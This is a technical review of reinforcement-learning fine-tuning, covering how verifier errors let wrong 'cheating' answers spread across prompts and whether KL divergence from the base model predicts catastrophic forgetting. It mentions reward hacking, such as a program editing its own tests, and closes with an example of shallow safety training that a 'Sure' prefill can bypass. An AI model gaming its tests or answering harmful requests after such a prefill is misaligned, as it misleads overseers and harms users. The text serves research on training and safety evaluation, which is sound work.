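### How cheating spreads between prompts

Verifiable rewards leave less room for error than learned ones, but the programs that check answers can still accept wrong ones. Li and colleagues studied how such mistakes affect training, using a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A tiny transformer multiplies single digits, choosing one of 100 two-digit strings for each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong string. In some runs the accepted wrong string differs from prompt to prompt, and in others it is the same for all prompts. The verifier's overall error rate is the same in both.

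On average across prompts, about 13% of the base model's accepted answers were wrong. The table shows by how many percentage points training without a KL penalty changed that share.

| Training method | Different wrong string on each prompt | Same wrong string on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO with sampled responses | −10 | +66 |

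The explanation is that all prompts share one set of parameters. Suppose the model gives a wrong string the same probability on every prompt, a fraction $u$ of prompts accept it, and the average pass rate is $V$. Where the verifier accepts the string, its reward is $1 - V$ above average. Where the verifier rejects it, the reward is $V$ below average. If an update on one prompt carries over equally to the others, the overall push is proportional to

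$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A string accepted for a quarter of prompts becomes less likely if the model already passes half the time, while one accepted for every prompt becomes more likely. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts sharing the string no longer mattered. The simple formula leaves out other effects of similar size, and the results varied with the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the end of training ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs with a shared wrong string.

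A KL penalty can undo changes in either direction. With a different wrong string on each prompt, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its original level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Part of that loss is unrelated to cheating, because a penalty this strong also leaves some problems unsolved. At the optimum, a prompt that the base model passes 5% of the time would be passed only 60% of the time. But the penalty also preserved a cheat that training would otherwise have made rare.

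*Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the KL penalty keeps cheating rare only if cheating was rare in the reference model and the divergence is small.

Fixing the verifier can do more, if developers fix the right mistakes. Li and colleagues started from a model with both kinds of wrong string and compared two repairs, each of which removed 64 accepted errors. The trained model was 98.7% accurate after they removed the shared string, compared with 90.9% after they removed the separate strings. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and had learned the wrong strings from planted examples, so these figures don't show how big the effect would be in a large model. But they do give developers a reason to look first for wrong answers that a verifier accepts across many prompts, such as a program that edits its own tests.

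## Whether KL from the base model predicts forgetting

Training without a KL penalty can improve the trained skill while weakening others that the training never tests, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting. Nobody can test everything a base model could do, so developers would like a warning sign that they can measure more easily. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim to have found one. They report that the amount a model forgets depends on

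$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the new task. A developer could therefore predict the damage to old abilities without any data from old tasks. The formula is the forward KL, not the reverse KL of an ordinary training log.

### The experiments behind the claim

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six older benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

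As the reinforcement-learning models improved on the new task, their scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models lost old abilities as they improved, most sharply in mathematics. The same contrast appeared when a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters was trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

The supervised models learned from answers generated by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, so they had to learn an unfamiliar style as well as the task. Training on another model's answers is common, but it makes a large divergence from the base model more likely.

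To look for the cause, the team built a much smaller test in which they could train every model to the end. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many different answer distributions were equally correct. The team then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. They collected about 500 runs for each training method, including checkpoints from partway through training.

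A quadratic function of the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network ($R^2 = 0.96$), but only 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates and point out that the errors around the curve average zero. The errors around any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this can't show that the remaining 29% is noise.

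The direction of the KL mattered little in the small network, where the reverse KL had an $R^2$ of 0.93. Total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, had an $R^2$ of 0.80. Measures of change in the network's parameters or internal activations had $R^2$ values from 0.34 to 0.58.

Forward KL also depends on how well the model has learned the new task. If the base model succeeds 20% of the time, raising the fine-tuned model's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the smallest possible forward KL from 3.2 to 5.0 nats, because the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving the base model's wrong answers. The smallest possible reverse KL rises only from 1.54 to 1.60 nats. Forward KLs can therefore be compared fairly only between models with similar success rates on the new task.

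### Training on the nearest correct labels

If a smaller KL causes less forgetting, a model should forget little when it is trained on labels as close as possible to the base model's own answers. The team could test this on the small network by using an oracle to calculate the closest distribution of correct labels for each picture.

Suppose the base network sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The oracle removes the odd digits and rescales the rest to 20% each. The reverse KL from the base network is only 0.11 nats, compared with 1.71 for labelling every even digit "0", as one of the team's ordinary supervised runs did. (The paper defines the oracle by forward KL, which is infinite here for every labelling that is always correct. Minimising the reverse KL gives the rescaled labels.)

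Supervised training on the oracle's labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. In another test, a network trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning network had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as the network it learned from. In this setting, then, forgetting depended more on the answers a network learned to give than on the training algorithm.

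The oracle test is better evidence than the correlation because the team changed the labels deliberately. But this also changed the course of training, including how much each update changed the network, so the test can't separate the effect of KL from that of smaller updates.

### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in training on the model's own responses and in pushing down wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

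| Method | Source of responses | Pushes down wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | Current model | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models | No | High |

The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL.

The paper's theoretical explanation starts from the policy that has the smallest reverse KL from the base model among all policies that are always correct. This policy keeps only the base model's correct answers and preserves their relative probabilities. The proof treats reinforcement learning as repeatedly filtering the current model's answers in the same way and then fitting the model to those that remain. Under the paper's assumptions, this process ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the base model.

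The theorem concerns reverse KL, whereas the forgetting law uses forward KL. At a given success rate, the same policy is closest to the base model under both measures, since each is smallest when the policy keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. The two measures can still rank other policies differently.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The reward must be 0 or 1, the model must fit the filtered answers almost exactly at each step, and the available policies must form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes that every policy gives every answer some probability and that at least one policy is always correct. These two assumptions conflict unless every answer is correct, although policies can come arbitrarily close to always being correct.

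Real training takes small gradient steps instead of fitting the filtered answers exactly, which can change the result. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one 0.6. If each answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, then at 99% accuracy the first correct answer is 24 times as likely as the second, up from three times in the base model. Li and colleagues found the same tendency when honest and cheating solutions earned equal rewards. The reverse KL is 1.02 nats, while the smallest possible value at that accuracy is 0.86. Supervised training that taught only the second answer would reach about 2.22 nats at the same accuracy. In this example, on-policy training stays fairly close to the base model but doesn't find the closest solution.

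### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown), and tested them on the other tasks along with mathematics and safety. Across the two smallest models, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting in a straight-line fit.

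The table gives the forward KL and then the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points. Both supervised methods trained only on correct answers, which came from the initial model in one method and from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the other.

| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
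| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, GRPO has the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six rows, of the two supervised models, the one with the larger KL forgot less. The KL that accompanies a given amount of forgetting also varies widely between tasks. Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown diverged by 70.6 nats and lost no points, while Qwen trained on its own MMLU answers diverged by 3 nats and lost 14 points.

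The correlation is stronger within each task than across all tasks pooled. Calculated from the table, it is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks, though each figure comes from only six models. Leaving out the GRPO models lowers the pooled correlation from 0.52 to 0.37. In these experiments, KL distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised training much better than it predicts which supervised models forget more.

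The oracle explanation doesn't easily account for the models trained on their own correct answers, because those answers come from the filtered distribution that the theory describes as closest. If the initial model succeeded 40% of the time, matching that distribution exactly would require a reverse KL of only 0.92 nats. The large forward KLs in the table suggest that training on data from a low-KL distribution doesn't guarantee a low-KL model. Most of the trained models seem to have ended far from their target distributions, probably because they trained for two passes on a limited sample of answers.

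When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, supervised training reached similar or higher accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of on-policy training without generating new answers at every step.

Their simulations with simple bell curves also show that the benefit has limits. When the starting policy had a single peak, the objective representing reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than the one representing supervised training. With separate peaks for old and new behaviour it caused less, but this advantage shrank as the new target moved further from the policy's existing behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for mixtures, in which a reverse-KL objective barely disturbs a well-separated old peak.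 But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that in this kind of theory the forward-KL objective fits only new data, while the reverse-KL objective fits a mixture that includes the old behaviour to be preserved. Because the targets differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction.

### Later tests

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that learned new facts from news-style passages or biomedical text. The correlation between per-token KL on the training text and loss of instruction-following or mathematical ability ranged from −0.55 to +0.54.

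All four correlations for the news passages were positive, and three of the four for biomedical text were negative. Each correlation covers only six training methods, and with six points it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results therefore neither confirm the law in this setting nor rule it out.

The same experiments show that a model's skills can change by very different amounts at a single KL from the base. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages, the Qwen model's mathematics score fell by 25 points, while its score on multi-step reasoning problems rose by about one point. The skills that had improved most during the model's earlier post-training usually declined most. The correlation between earlier gain and later decline was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. A developer who wants to know which abilities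 are at risk may therefore learn more from the model's training history than from its KL.

Reinforcement learning can also cause considerable forgetting when a model learns several tasks in sequence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, one after another, ranging from medical questions to navigation. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% when tested immediately after each task but 48.5% on the same tasks at the end. With supervised training, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%, a drop about twice as large.

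Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that a model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than a supervised one, despite having a larger KL. They suggest that it preserved more of the attention heads the base model relied on. This is weak evidence against the law, because they measured KL on old tasks, gave no KL values, and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

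Other results agree with this pattern. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as per-token KL from the starting model grew, with smaller losses in larger models. *GFT* (2026) found the largest KL and the most forgetting in supervised training, and little of either in GRPO. But some papers rely on the law without testing it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes it in a proof, and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) uses it to explain why robot models forget little when trained on a series of tasks by reinforcement learning.

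### Whether the new-task KL can be the cause

The KL on chemistry questions measures change only in the model's answers to those questions. A model with separate parameters for each task could change completely on chemistry and stay the same on programming. KL on the new task can therefore predict forgetting only because tasks share parameters and ordinary training changes those parameters in similar ways.

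For a small parameter update $\delta$, the KL on each task is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, but the sensitivity matrix $F$ differs between tasks. If two training runs move the parameters in the same direction, the run that moves them further has the higher KL on both new and old tasks. If the runs move the parameters in different directions, they can have the same KL on the new task and almost any KL on an old one. The small network had one new task and one old task, which may partly explain its close fit.

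The KL on old tasks has a more direct connection to forgetting. Luo and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the divergence of the new model from the old one per response, averaged over the old model's responses to old prompts. At 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by no more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points and guarantees nothing, though the actual loss may be small, since a model can reword its answers without making them worse.

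*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits Shenfeld and colleagues with a bound of this kind on old prompts. The 2025 version of their paper, *RL's Razor*, has no such bound, and its law relating KL to forgetting uses prompts from the new task.

If KL on the new task caused forgetting, lowering it with a penalty should reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO forgot roughly as little without a penalty as with one, except when Llama learned instruction following. This is weak evidence against causation, because there was so little forgetting to prevent. In the sequence of five tasks, GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 52.2% with a penalty and 48.5% without one, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain across model sizes. They also say that *RL's Razor* attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to the KL penalty, although the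 language-model runs in that paper had no penalty.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found equally mixed results in supervised training. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the news passages, a penalty prevented most of the decline in its mathematics performance, but the model also learned less of the news. The penalty made Llama slightly worse at following instructions.

Combining a penalty with replay, which mixes in text resembling the model's earlier training data, works better. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the combination nearly eliminated forgetting with only a mild loss in learning. Because replay trains the model directly on such text, it can protect old abilities even when answers on the new task change a great deal. A forgetting curve from runs without replay may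 therefore not apply to runs that use it.

KL on the new task probably measures how strongly training has changed the model. It is useful for comparing similar runs on the same task, but much less useful for comparing different tasks or judging whether the model has kept a particular ability.

### Where in a response the divergence lies

A total KL also does not show where in the response the change occurred. One large change at the start can give the same total as hundreds of slight changes in wording.

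Suppose a base model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. Safety training changes these to 1% and 99%, but after either opening the trained model continues exactly as the base model would. The reverse KL is 2.2 nats, all of it at the first token. The total would be the same for a 225-token response if the base model chose evenly between two words at every token and training shifted each choice to 57% and 43%.

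The two changes have very different consequences for safety. If someone can start the reply with "Sure", the first model answers the harmful request just as the base model would, because its training changed only how often it starts that way. Dividing the total KL by the length of the response makes this harder to see, because 2.2 nats over 225 tokens is only about 0.01 nats per token.

Later fine-tuning could also undo such a change with little divergence. Returning the opening to its original probabilities takes 3.8 nats on the harmful request, while the supervised models that Chen and colleagues trained on instruction following diverged by 25 to 61 nats on that task. If the new task contains no harmful requests, the KL measured on it doesn't include the reversal.

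Where the divergence occurs in a response also matters for ordinary skills. When a model learns mathematics from another model's solutions, much of the divergence may come from phrasing and layout, while a few tokens determine whether the answer is right. A developer can distinguish these by averaging the log-likelihood ratio separately over the opening, the reasoning and the final answer.

Even that breakdown can miss a shallow safety change if it uses only the tuned model's own responses, because 99% of them begin with "Sorry". To check whether training affected more than the first word, a developer has to give both models the same harmful request, start the response with "Sure", and compare how they would continue. In the example, the divergence after "Sure" is zero.
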